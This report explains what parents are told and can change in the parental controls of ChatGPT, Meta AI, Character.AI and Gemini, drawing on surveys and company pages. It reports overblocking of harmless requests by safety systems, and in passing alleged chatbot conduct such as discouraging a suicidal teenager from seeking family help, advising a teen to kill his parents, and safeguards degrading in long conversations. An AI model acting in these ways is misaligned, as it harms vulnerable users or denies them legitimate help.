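# Parental controls for AI assistants: what caregivers are told and what they can change

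## What are parental controls for an AI assistant?

Parental controls for an AI assistant let a parent or guardian adjust a child's use of a program such as ChatGPT and learn a limited amount about that use. An AI assistant, or chatbot, replies in ordinary language to almost any request, so a child may use the same program for algebra, stories and advice about friendships. In ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, the parent first links their own account to the child's. The parent can then turn off certain features, set hours when the assistant is unavailable, and receive a message if the company thinks the child may be in serious danger, but cannot read the child's conversations.

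### Who uses assistants, and which parents know

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, surveyed 1,204 American children in March and found that 67% of those aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). The share rose from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17. The organisation's second survey of the year found a lower figure for the youngest group. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had tried a chatbot or a companion, which is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or fictional character (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). "About half" is probably the safest estimate for this age group. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, so controls that begin with a teenager's account do little for a nine-year-old, who should not have an account.

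Some parents don't know whether their teenager uses chatbots. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 American parents and their teenagers in autumn 2025 for *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. About three in ten parents were not sure, and 18% said their teenager did not use chatbots. Since that 18% is well below the actual share of non-users, few parents seem to have been confidently wrong. Roughly four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

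The uses that worry parents most are a minority, though not a negligible one. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reported that 12% of teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 18% of parents said they would be comfortable with that. Common Sense Media asked a broader question and found that 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Children also often don't tell an adult when something goes wrong. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

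### How the controls came about

The controls followed deaths and lawsuits. In 2024 American families sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. One suit blamed the service for a wrongful death, and another alleged that it had advised a 17-year-old to kill his parents (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*). In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they also alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening.

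If the last allegation is right, OpenAI could already detect, at least some of the time, that a child was in danger, but had no way to alert anyone who could help. The company's own account from that month, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), is consistent with this. It described a team of human reviewers for users who planned to harm others. For self-harm, it described trained responses and hotline referrals, and it promised that parental controls would come soon. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that ChatGPT was not bound by the mandatory reporting rules that apply to human therapists.

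A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI gave itself one month to launch parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to their teenager's and change a few settings, and the system could send an alert to a parent's phone if the teenager seemed to be in distress.

### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 14-year-old has spent the evening telling ChatGPT that nothing seems worth doing, and then asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Her account is linked to her father's.

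The language model that writes ChatGPT's replies handles the message first. OpenAI has trained it to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and point the user to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18. Under these, the model should take extra care with self-harm, disordered eating, sexual roleplay and several other subjects, and should encourage the teenager to find support offline. The model might refuse the girl's question outright, or answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. A refusal or a heavily restricted answer is a block. If she had been writing a health-class report on medicine labels, the same refusal would have been overblocking, which means blocking a harmless request. The opposite error is leak-through, in which an unsuitable answer reaches the child.

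A separate program, called a classifier, also checks the exchange by sorting material into categories, such as self-harm or graphic violence, and estimating how severe it is. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and the system stops a reply if a classifier finds that it breaks the model's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this second check had also missed some content, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

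A detected case can also go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that when the company's "systems detect potential harm", a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, and that the company contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says that people still review possible cases of self-harm, and now disordered eating, before parents are notified. Notices about violence may follow a different review process.

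If the reviewers judge the girl's case serious, her father gets an email, text message or phone notification. The alert gives the type of concern and where to find help, but does not include the conversation or quote from it. One alert sent to testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) referred only to a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm".

The father might receive no alert for several reasons. The detection system might underestimate the risk in the evening's messages, or a reviewer might read them as ordinary sadness. His daughter might have unlinked the accounts the week before, which she can do at any time, although OpenAI would have told him. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that all is well. OpenAI also said at launch that it would sometimes send an alert when there was no serious concern, and that it preferred these false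 alarms to staying silent. Any such system has an alert threshold, the point at which the signs are strong or frequent enough to justify a message. Lowering it means fewer missed crises but more false alarms.

### Safeguards, settings, alerts and summaries

Everything that shaped the reply to the girl was a safeguard, a protection that OpenAI builds into the assistant for young users. Since August 2026, when it published *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI has applied safeguards automatically, without needing a parent's involvement, to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. The father's message was an alert, which does depend on a parent because OpenAI has nobody to send it to without a linked account.

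A setting is something the parent can switch on or off or schedule, such as voice mode, image generation or the "quiet hours" during which ChatGPT will not open. One safeguard is also a setting. Linking an account adds protection against graphic content, violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, among other things, and OpenAI lets the parent turn this protection off. The other safeguards for teenagers stay on whatever the parent does.

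A summary is a periodic overview of a child's use, by topic or by count, without the text of the conversations. It might show a parent that most of the week's chats were about chemistry and a few were about sleep. OpenAI does not list such summaries among ChatGPT's controls.

The switch labelled "Reduce sensitive content" changes what ChatGPT produces and has no connection to the alerts parents receive. A mother who sees that it is on might reasonably expect to hear when her son asks for such content, but ChatGPT can refuse a violent roleplay ten times in an evening without any message to her. An alert can also follow a conversation in which ChatGPT responded as it should, because the trigger is the child's apparent danger.

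Parents can ask of any AI assistant what they will be told and what they can change. Alerts and summaries give parents information, and settings let them make changes. Parents can't see most of the safeguards working or adjust them, even though these safeguards probably do more than anything else to determine what a child reads.

### Why older tools fit poorly

The first parental controls for AI assistants borrowed heavily from tools parents already had, such as web filters, screen-time limits and activity logs. Driscoll and colleagues describe most existing tools as coarse because they control whether, when and where a child can use AI but have little effect on the conversation itself.

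A web filter blocks sites on a categorized list or pages that contain forbidden words. An AI assistant writes each answer when the child asks for it, so there is no separate address to list for an answer a parent would want to stop. That answer appears in the same window as homework help, and a site list can therefore block only the whole assistant or none of it. Keyword filters work little better, because "suicide" can appear in an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and a child in real distress may never type the word.

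Screen-time limits have a different weakness. They measure only how long a child uses an assistant, so they can't distinguish twenty minutes of practicing French verbs from twenty minutes of expressing despair. An activity log can usefully show that a child opened ChatGPT at eleven at night, but it can't show why unless it includes the conversation, and reading that is close to reading the child's diary.

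Time causes a further problem, because risk in a conversation can build over many turns. The painkiller question is unremarkable alone and alarming after the evening that preceded it. In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company explained that warning signs may even lie in separate conversations, each of which appears harmless. Its remedy is a set of short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger, which the model can draw on in later chats. (OpenAI calls these "safety summaries". They inform the model's replies and have nothing to do with summaries for parents.)

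OpenAI reported that its changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company ran the tests itself on deliberately difficult cases and did not give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the model still gets such conversations wrong. Danger can develop over a long conversation, which is also where the safeguards have been least reliable. In August 2025 OpenAI conceded that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld.

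### What parents do with the tools

Parental mediation is researchers' term for how parents regulate, discuss and keep track of their children's media use. Driscoll and colleagues distinguish four styles, drawn from earlier research about the internet. The last column below matches these styles to the tools for AI assistants.

| Style | What the parent does | Familiar example | Nearest tool in an AI assistant |
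|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks afterwards what the child did online | Reading the browser history | Summaries; alerts, for serious concerns only |
| Restricting content | Sets and enforces rules about what the child may use, and for how long | "No social media before 14" | Settings that put a family rule into effect, such as quiet hours |
| Talking about safety | Explains dangers and gives guidance, before or during use | A conversation about strangers online | None directly; an alert may prompt a conversation |
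| Technical restriction | Has software enforce limits automatically | A web filter | Safeguards, and settings that remove a feature |

Some controls match these styles only loosely. Quiet hours fit two styles, since the parent makes the rule and the software enforces it. Alerts are an unusual form of monitoring, because the company does the monitoring and tells the parent only about what it considers serious. The tools support talking the least. This is unfortunate, because the earlier research that Driscoll and colleagues review favours approaches that help children learn to regulate themselves, and suggests that relying too much on restriction can hold that learning back. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of children said that no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely.

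Parents' own accounts show a similar pattern. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, including general assistants used for company or support. They sorted parents' strategies into a slightly different set of four. Restriction appeared in 39% of the posts from parenting forums, supervision in 37%, and using the AI together with the child in 3%. Only 139 of the posts came from parents, and people who post about a chatbot are likely to be worried already, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

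Berkane and colleagues offer a more useful explanation for the pattern, which is that parents act on what they can see from outside the conversation. Parents can notice hours of use at night, and sexual messages stand out if they read the log. A teenager's complaint to a chatbot about a fight with a friend gives parents neither kind of sign. Teenagers described this sort of emotional support more often than any other use, in 31% of their posts, compared with 19% of parents' posts.

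## What does ChatGPT tell parents, and what can they change?

As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI alerts parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's to serious concerns about self-harm, disordered eating and violence. Parents can adjust eleven settings and choose whether alerts arrive by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI's help page describes no way for parents to choose which of these concerns trigger an alert or how serious a concern must be to trigger one.

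OpenAI revises that help page often. Between early August and late November, it added two settings and three kinds of alert, and reversed the default listed for another setting.

### The teenager's account

Parents link to an account in ChatGPT for Teens, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers. It is not a separate app or model. OpenAI estimates a user's age from how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they gave. An adult mistaken for a teenager can leave ChatGPT for Teens by verifying their age. OpenAI began the rollout on free and paid personal plans on 18 August and expected to complete it in Australia on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In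 Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

In study mode, ChatGPT offers hints and guiding questions before it gives an answer. It may suggest this mode when a teenager seems to want a shortcut through an assignment. Teenagers also see reminders to take breaks and a caution about uploading private images. Under OpenAI's principles for this age group, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

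Teenagers with no linked parent get all of this too, but they set their own study hours and quiet hours, as the Youth AI Safety Institute points out.

### Linking and unlinking

Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, by phone number or email address, and the other has to accept it, so a parent can't place controls on the account of a teenager who refuses. One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. If a teenager's parents live apart, only one of them receives the alerts and manages the settings, and that parent has to pass on anything the other should know. Teenagers can see which settings are on but can't change the ones their parent manages.

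Either the parent or the teenager can also end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Once the link ends, the parent can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts, though the age-based safeguards should remain. To restore the link, either can send a new invitation, which the other has to accept.

The link ends automatically when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies both people, removes the teen protections and stops the alerts. If the system does this too soon, only the account holder can correct the mistake, through age verification, and a 16-year-old may be slow to do so. Adults have a separate, optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets them name one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious concern involving suicide.

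### What triggers an alert

The alert list depends partly on which part of ChatGPT the teenager is using. Chat is the ordinary conversation window. ChatGPT Work is an agent that carries out longer tasks, such as researching a topic and producing a document. Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing software.

| Trigger | Who reviews it before the alert | Where it applies | What the message may contain |
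|---|---|---|---|
| Serious self-harm concern | Specially trained reviewers | No limit stated | Type of concern; support resources |
| Behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern | Specially trained reviewers | Chat only, not Work or Codex | Type of concern; support resources |
| OpenAI permanently closes the account over conversations relating to acts of violence | Process may differ | No limit stated | Type of concern; news of the closure; how to contact OpenAI |
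| ChatGPT ends a conversation over a serious concern about violence or harm to others (still rolling out) | Process may differ | Chat only, not Work, Codex or voice mode | Type of concern; news that the conversation ended |
| ChatGPT temporarily suspends the account over a serious concern about violence or harm to others (still rolling out) | Process may differ | Chat only, not Work, Codex or voice mode | Type of concern; news of the suspension |

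Alerts don't include a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide one afterwards. OpenAI advises parents who receive an alert to check in with their child, ask about the child's immediate safety and listen without judgment. Parents could ask to see the conversation on the child's phone, but the child may have hidden it. Since October, users on personal plans have been able to hide chosen chats behind a PIN, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention no age limit for this feature.

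The message about a closed account is similarly brief. In OpenAI's example, described in Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, the parent first receives notice of an "important update" about the child's account. The parent can then click through to a longer message, where they learn that OpenAI has deactivated the account for violating its policy on acts of violence.

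OpenAI has become less definite about its review of violent conversations. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company explained that automated systems flag possible threats and trained staff then read the exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns in the user's behaviour. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. In an early-August version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI still described a small team of reviewers who assessed violence as well as self-harm. By late November, the company promised human review before an alert only in cases of self-harm and disordered eating.

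The newest alerts probably explain the change. ChatGPT most likely has to rely on software alone to decide whether to end a conversation while a teenager is typing. If no one checks that decision before the parent gets an alert, the alert would be weaker evidence of danger than one about self-harm, which at least one trained person has judged to be serious.

According to a 13 July 2026 update to OpenAI's *Przedstawiamy kontrolę rodzicielską* (2025), the Polish edition of its launch announcement, fiction, gaming, discussion of news and politics, general anger and abstract questions should not trigger the alerts for violence. Parents should therefore not receive an alert if their son plots a murder mystery with ChatGPT, provided the system classifies the story as fiction.

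OpenAI has disclosed less about eating disorders. In August, a reporter for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* asked which conversations about them would trigger an alert. OpenAI replied only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could do so. Its current wording, behaviour "associated with disordered eating", is broader because it could include skipping meals or exercising compulsively, but OpenAI still gives no examples. One critic in the same article wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people do this work and how long they spend on each case. The help page gives none of these figures. They would help parents judge how careful the reviews are, and review is the main protection against false alarms.

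The listed alerts don't cover all disciplinary action against a teenager. OpenAI may warn a user about harmful content, harassment or attempts to get around safety filters, and it may close an account for harassment or fraud. The alerts cover a permanent closure only if it relates to violence, so a parent whose son loses his account for harassing a classmate may not find out unless he tells them.

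Being on the list also doesn't guarantee an alert. Alerts can take a few hours to become active after accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and the institute received no alerts.

### How the alert list grew

When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, self-harm was the only subject ChatGPT alerted parents about, and this was still the case in April 2026. At launch, the company said it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

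In July 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI also began to alert parents when it closed a linked teenager's account over violence. The company had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the authorities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, according to Engadget. OpenAI had consulted Moonshot, a firm that works to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called such alerts "a critical first step" in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).

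Unlike the self-harm alerts, these alerts follow an action OpenAI has taken on the account. Under the July rule, a teenager's violent messages might worry a reviewer for weeks, but his parents would hear nothing until the company decided to ban him. The alerts now rolling out should reach some parents sooner, because ChatGPT can end a conversation or suspend an account well before a permanent closure.

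OpenAI announced the alerts about disordered eating on 18 August, together with ChatGPT for Teens. The help page listed them by late November, without a start date. The release notes from late June to the end of October included many other changes, such as sticker packs and restaurant bookings, but none to parental controls or alerts. A parent who linked an account in 2025 has to go back to the help page to find out what the alerts now cover.

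### What parents can change

Once the accounts are linked, the parent finds these settings under the teenager's name:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra safeguards against sensitive or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Whether ChatGPT uses details it has saved about the teenager to personalise replies | On where available; may be off in some regions |
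| Health | Whether the teenager can use the Health feature and connect health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Whether code that ChatGPT Work runs can connect to online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites in its built-in browser | On |
| Voice mode | Whether the teenager can talk with ChatGPT aloud | On |
| Image generation | Whether the teenager can create and edit images | On |
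| Study mode | Whether new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Study hours | Times when new chats start in study mode | Off, with no hours scheduled |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all | Off, with no hours scheduled |

If a parent links an account and changes nothing, every available feature stays on and there are no time limits. The default most worth checking is "Improve the model for everyone," the setting for model training. OpenAI listed it as off by default in early August but as on by late November. The help page doesn't explain the difference, and parents who read the earlier version may be wrong to assume that their child's conversations are excluded from training.

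Parents can also turn off Health, a feature that lets users connect medical records and data from Apple's health app. When OpenAI introduced it in July, only American adults could use it. OpenAI now offers it to eligible teenagers too, although some data sources may not accept them or may require a parent's permission. If the parent turns Health off, OpenAI disconnects it and deletes the synced data, but the teenager's existing chats remain and the teenager can still ask ordinary health questions. Whether Health is on or off, the parent can't see the health data or the conversations about it.

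Several settings do less than a parent might expect from their names. Turning off "Cloud browser" stops ChatGPT Work from using its own browser, and turning off "Codex network access" stops the code it runs from going online. Neither affects ChatGPT's search function or the plugins that connect it to other services, so turning off both doesn't keep the assistant off the internet. Study mode and study hours only determine how a new chat begins. They don't apply to chats in Projects, where users group related work, or in GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT.

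Quiet hours are the only setting that turns off ChatGPT entirely, including ChatGPT Work. In August, parents could schedule only one period of quiet hours, but they can now schedule several. A parent could turn ChatGPT off during the school day and from 10 p.m., leaving it available for homework in between.

Parents can change some settings by asking ChatGPT. If a father types that he wants to turn off image generation for his son, ChatGPT shows him the proposed change to allow or deny. Parents have to set study hours and quiet hours from the menu instead. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a conversation his son has already started may continue under the old settings.

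### What "Reduce sensitive content" changes

This setting covers graphic content, violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, and it may also make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting or body shaming. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says the setting makes unsuitable replies less likely but doesn't guarantee that every reply will be appropriate.

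In 2025, a teenager's account received this protection when a parent linked to it. OpenAI now turns it on by default for every account in ChatGPT for Teens, with or without a linked parent, and teenagers can't turn it off themselves. Linking now matters here mainly because OpenAI says a linked parent "may be able to" remove the protection.

Suppose a 16-year-old is writing a play about the First World War and finds ChatGPT's battle scenes too tame. His mother can turn the setting off, but she can't loosen it for violence alone. Turning it off also removes the extra caution about dieting and sexual roleplay, which she may want to keep.

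He still wouldn't have an adult's account, because the other safeguards for teenagers stay on. OpenAI doesn't list which replies would change. Its principles for users under 18 separately rule out first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic, so turning off the setting probably doesn't permit that. The battle scenes might become more vivid, but his mother can only find out by trying the same request on his account before and after the change.

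A user can report an unsuitable ChatGPT reply by selecting the thumbs-down icon beneath it. Parents can't open their child's conversations from their own account, so they need the child to report the reply or show them the screen.

### Whether parents can adjust the alerts

Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Parents can review the available ways to receive them under "Manage notifications", and the options depend on which contact details OpenAI has. At launch, OpenAI sent each alert by email, text message and phone notification unless the parent had opted out.

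OpenAI doesn't describe any way for parents to choose which concerns trigger alerts or to change the threshold for sending them. A mother whose daughter is recovering from anorexia might want to hear about the first signs of a relapse, even if a reviewer who doesn't know the girl's history wouldn't yet consider them serious. Another parent who has received two false alarms about a son who writes bleak poetry might want OpenAI to wait for stronger evidence before alerting them again. Both get alerts for the same concerns, at the same threshold, as every other linked parent.

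## What do Meta AI, Character.AI, Gemini and other assistants tell parents?

Meta shows parents a list of the topics their teenager has recently raised with its assistant, and alerts them to signs of suicide or self-harm. Character.AI emails parents a weekly report on how long their teenager used the service and which characters they interacted with. Google tells parents almost nothing about what a child discusses with its assistant, Gemini, but lets them turn it off. None of these companies sends parents the text of a conversation.

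### Meta's list of topics

Meta AI is the assistant inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Parents can see some of how a teenager uses it through supervision, Meta's version of a linked account. In April 2026 Meta added, and announced in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, a list of the topics the teenager has asked about in the past seven days. Parents can't see the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies.

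Meta sorts questions into 16 broad topics, each with its own sub-topics. Its help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, gives several sample questions, including these:

| What the teenager asks | Topic the parent sees | Sub-topics listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| How photosynthesis works for plants on a shaded forest floor | Academics | Skilled professions, humanities, math, sciences |
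| What would make an easy after-school snack | Lifestyle | Beauty and fashion, food and drink, holidays, home and garden, parties, animals |
| How to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him | Relationships | Couples, families, friendships, interactions with AI, parenting, relationship struggles, self-identity, community relationships |

The sub-topics are easy to misread because Meta lists every possible sub-topic under a topic, even if the child's question fell under only one. A mother whose son asked how long a sprained ankle takes to heal will see substance use and recovery listed under "Health and Well-being", just as she would if he had asked about drugs. Meta explains this on its help page, but a parent who hasn't read it could easily start a conversation about drugs with a child who never asked about them.

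The list has other gaps. It holds at most ten topics, and Meta doesn't explain which ones it drops when a teenager has raised more. Meta also doesn't mention showing how many questions a teenager asked about each topic, so one question about a celebrity couple and a week of nightly messages about a breakup could each appear as a single line. Each list covers only one app, so a father who checks Instagram won't see what his daughter asked in Messenger. An empty list could mean that she hasn't used Meta AI, or that her messages were too short or vague for Meta to classify.

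Meta also says that it shows parents the topic of a question "even if Meta AI didn’t respond" to it. If so, a parent would see some sign of a blocked question, which they usually don't when ChatGPT refuses one. But Meta doesn't describe any mark that separates declined questions from answered ones, and none of the 16 topics is specific to sex, violence or self-harm. A request for sexual roleplay might appear under "Relationships", where it would look the same as the question about the friend's siblings. Meta's help page doesn't repeat the statement about declined questions or include one among its examples, so the April announcement is the only source for the claim.

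Teenagers can see the same list of topics as their parents. Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on eleven questions parents can use to start a conversation, one of which begins with a topic from the list. The accompanying advice is to look at the topics together, so the teenager doesn't feel the parent is collecting evidence against them. This is one of the few tools for AI assistants that directly helps parents and teenagers talk to each other.

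### Meta's alerts about suicide and self-harm

On 16 July 2026, Meta began sending alerts about conversations with Meta AI, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk* (2026). The alerts went first to parents who used Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. The first rollout did not include parents in Brazil, who had been among the first to get the list of topics.

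According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, a dedicated AI system looks for conversations that suggest a teenager may be at risk. A person reviews every conversation it flags, and if the case warrants it, the parent receives an alert with expert advice on how to talk to the child. Meta promised this review "as we continue to improve our detection", which would allow it to stop having people review every case once it trusts the software.

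The system is meant to catch "a clear reference" to self-harm, "even if that reference is subtle". Subtle references are usually unclear, so Meta probably means indirect language whose meaning is still plain, such as a girl asking who would take care of her dog if she weren't around next year. Meta says it will alert the parent even when the intent is ambiguous, and accept that some alerts will be false alarms.

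That sounds like a lower alert threshold than OpenAI's, which requires a "serious" concern. But OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, and neither company's wording shows what its reviewers require before an alert goes out. Meta doesn't say in its announcement how many conversations the system flags, how many of those lead to an alert or how long the review takes.

Meta was already alerting parents when a teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. It doesn't mention requiring repetition for alerts about conversations with its assistant, so a single message may be enough to trigger one. That would be sensible, because a message can contain a plan for suicide or self-harm, while a search for "suicide" could be for a school assignment.

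More than 75 outside clinicians reviewed Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and Meta is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. They reviewed the replies, not the detection system, so their involvement is little evidence of how accurate the alerts are. The announcement also quotes Larry Magid, the head of the non-profit ConnectSafely, who praised Meta's balance between privacy and safety. ConnectSafely has received money from Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI, as Magid disclosed in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* (2025).

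Meta said in July that it was building a way to contact emergency services if an adult or teenager appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide while talking to Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year.

### What parents can change in Meta AI

Parents can make Meta AI stricter by turning on Limited Content, an Instagram setting that Meta extended to the assistant in July. Meta already trains the assistant to refuse some requests from teenagers, including those for romantic or sexual conversations and recipes for alcoholic drinks. With Limited Content on, it refuses more kinds of requests. Meta doesn't list the additional subjects, and the setting seems likely to block some harmless requests too.

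This is nearly the reverse of ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting, because the parent adds protection instead of removing it. Limited Content also applies to the rest of Instagram, so a parent who only wants a more cautious assistant must also accept a more restricted feed for their child.

Meta's help page lists time limits and scheduled breaks for each app, but no switch for Meta AI alone. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that the limits can be as low as 15 minutes a day and include time spent with AI. They also promised controls that would let parents block particular Meta AI characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, although the general assistant would remain available.

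Parents have had no reason to use those controls. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, and its help page still says that teenagers can chat only with Meta AI.

### Character.AI's weekly email

Character.AI launched its Parental Insights email in March 2025. At launch, it showed a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they used most and the time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The company's Safety Center described much the same contents in July 2026, according to a copy in *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool* by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. The email doesn't include transcripts of the teenager's chats.

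The teenager has to start the process by entering a parent's email address under "Preferences". They can add more than one address, so parents who live apart can both receive the report, which isn't possible with ChatGPT's alerts. But ConductAtlas found no description of a way for a parent to request the report, and a teenager who doesn't want to share anything can choose not to send the invitation.

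Stopping the report is harder. When a teenager asks to remove the parent's address, Character.AI emails the parent, who has to confirm the request. If the process works as described, a parent can keep the reports coming by declining. Futurism reporters tested an earlier version of this protection and found that Character.AI did email the parent when a teenager turned the reports off. In ChatGPT, by contrast, a teenager can end the link to a parent without that parent's agreement.

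A parent can learn more from a character's name than from a broad topic. Futurism pointed out that the service had hosted openly violent and sexually suggestive characters, which a parent might recognise in the list. Many names are much less informative. A child who spent six hours with "Alex" could have been on a fantasy quest, in a simulated romance or getting help with a short story, and the email wouldn't show which.

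Character.AI has since stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters, the activity that worried parents most. The ban took effect on 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Under-18s can still make videos, stories and streams with characters, and they have a two-hour daily limit. If a teenager follows the rules, the weekly report must now mostly cover these other activities.

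Character.AI may soon have no teenage users to report on. It filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 in order to sell the business, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform. Adult users' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

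The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to teenagers' accounts or whether the new owner will accept new users under 18. Character.AI lets users export their data, and a teenager who wants to keep their stories would be wise to export them before the sale closes.

### Gemini's on/off switch

Gemini stays off for a child under 13, or under the equivalent age in some countries, until a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's app for managing a child's account and devices. Google says on its help page that it emails the parent when the child first activates Gemini. The parent can turn Gemini off at any time.

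That email is the only notice about Gemini use that the help page describes. According to Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Google filters Gemini's answers to minors but has no way to tell parents what their children discuss with it. Parents can look up some saved activity on a child's own device, according to Google's *Manage your child's Google Account with Family Link*. They probably won't find Gemini conversations there if the child is under 13, because Google doesn't offer that age group Keep Activity, the setting that saves conversations.

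Google puts much of the responsibility on parents. It advises them to explore Gemini with their child and explain that it isn't a friend or somewhere to discuss personal problems or secrets. This advice is sound, but many children won't follow it. Google also has extra filters for minors that are meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, saying it has human emotions or playing a harmful character, though it warns that they are imperfect.

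Google appears to be adding alerts for parents. Schenck, a reporter for the technology site Android Authority, described unreleased text in Google's Android app that would tell a child that "safety notifications are on" and that Gemini will notify their parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. The text doesn't show what the parent would receive.

Other unreleased text points to a daily time limit, after which Gemini would lock until the limit reset. For now, parents can only allow Gemini or block it entirely, as Oberoi noted in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (2026). It isn't clear whether the limit would also apply when a child opens Gemini inside another app, such as Google Messages. Companies sometimes abandon features at this stage, so parents shouldn't count on either feature.

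On 1 December, Google released Ask Family Link, an assistant for parents that runs on Gemini. According to *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026), parents can ask it to adjust controls, explain a child's screen time or offer guidance. It should spare them some searching through menus. Google doesn't present it as a way to learn what a child has discussed with Gemini.

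Children can also encounter Google's AI outside Gemini. Schenck mentions a lawsuit, filed in November, which alleges that teenagers discussed suicide with AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and that their parents received no warning. The switch described on Google's help page is for Gemini Apps and may not cover AI Mode.

### Which assistants exclude minors

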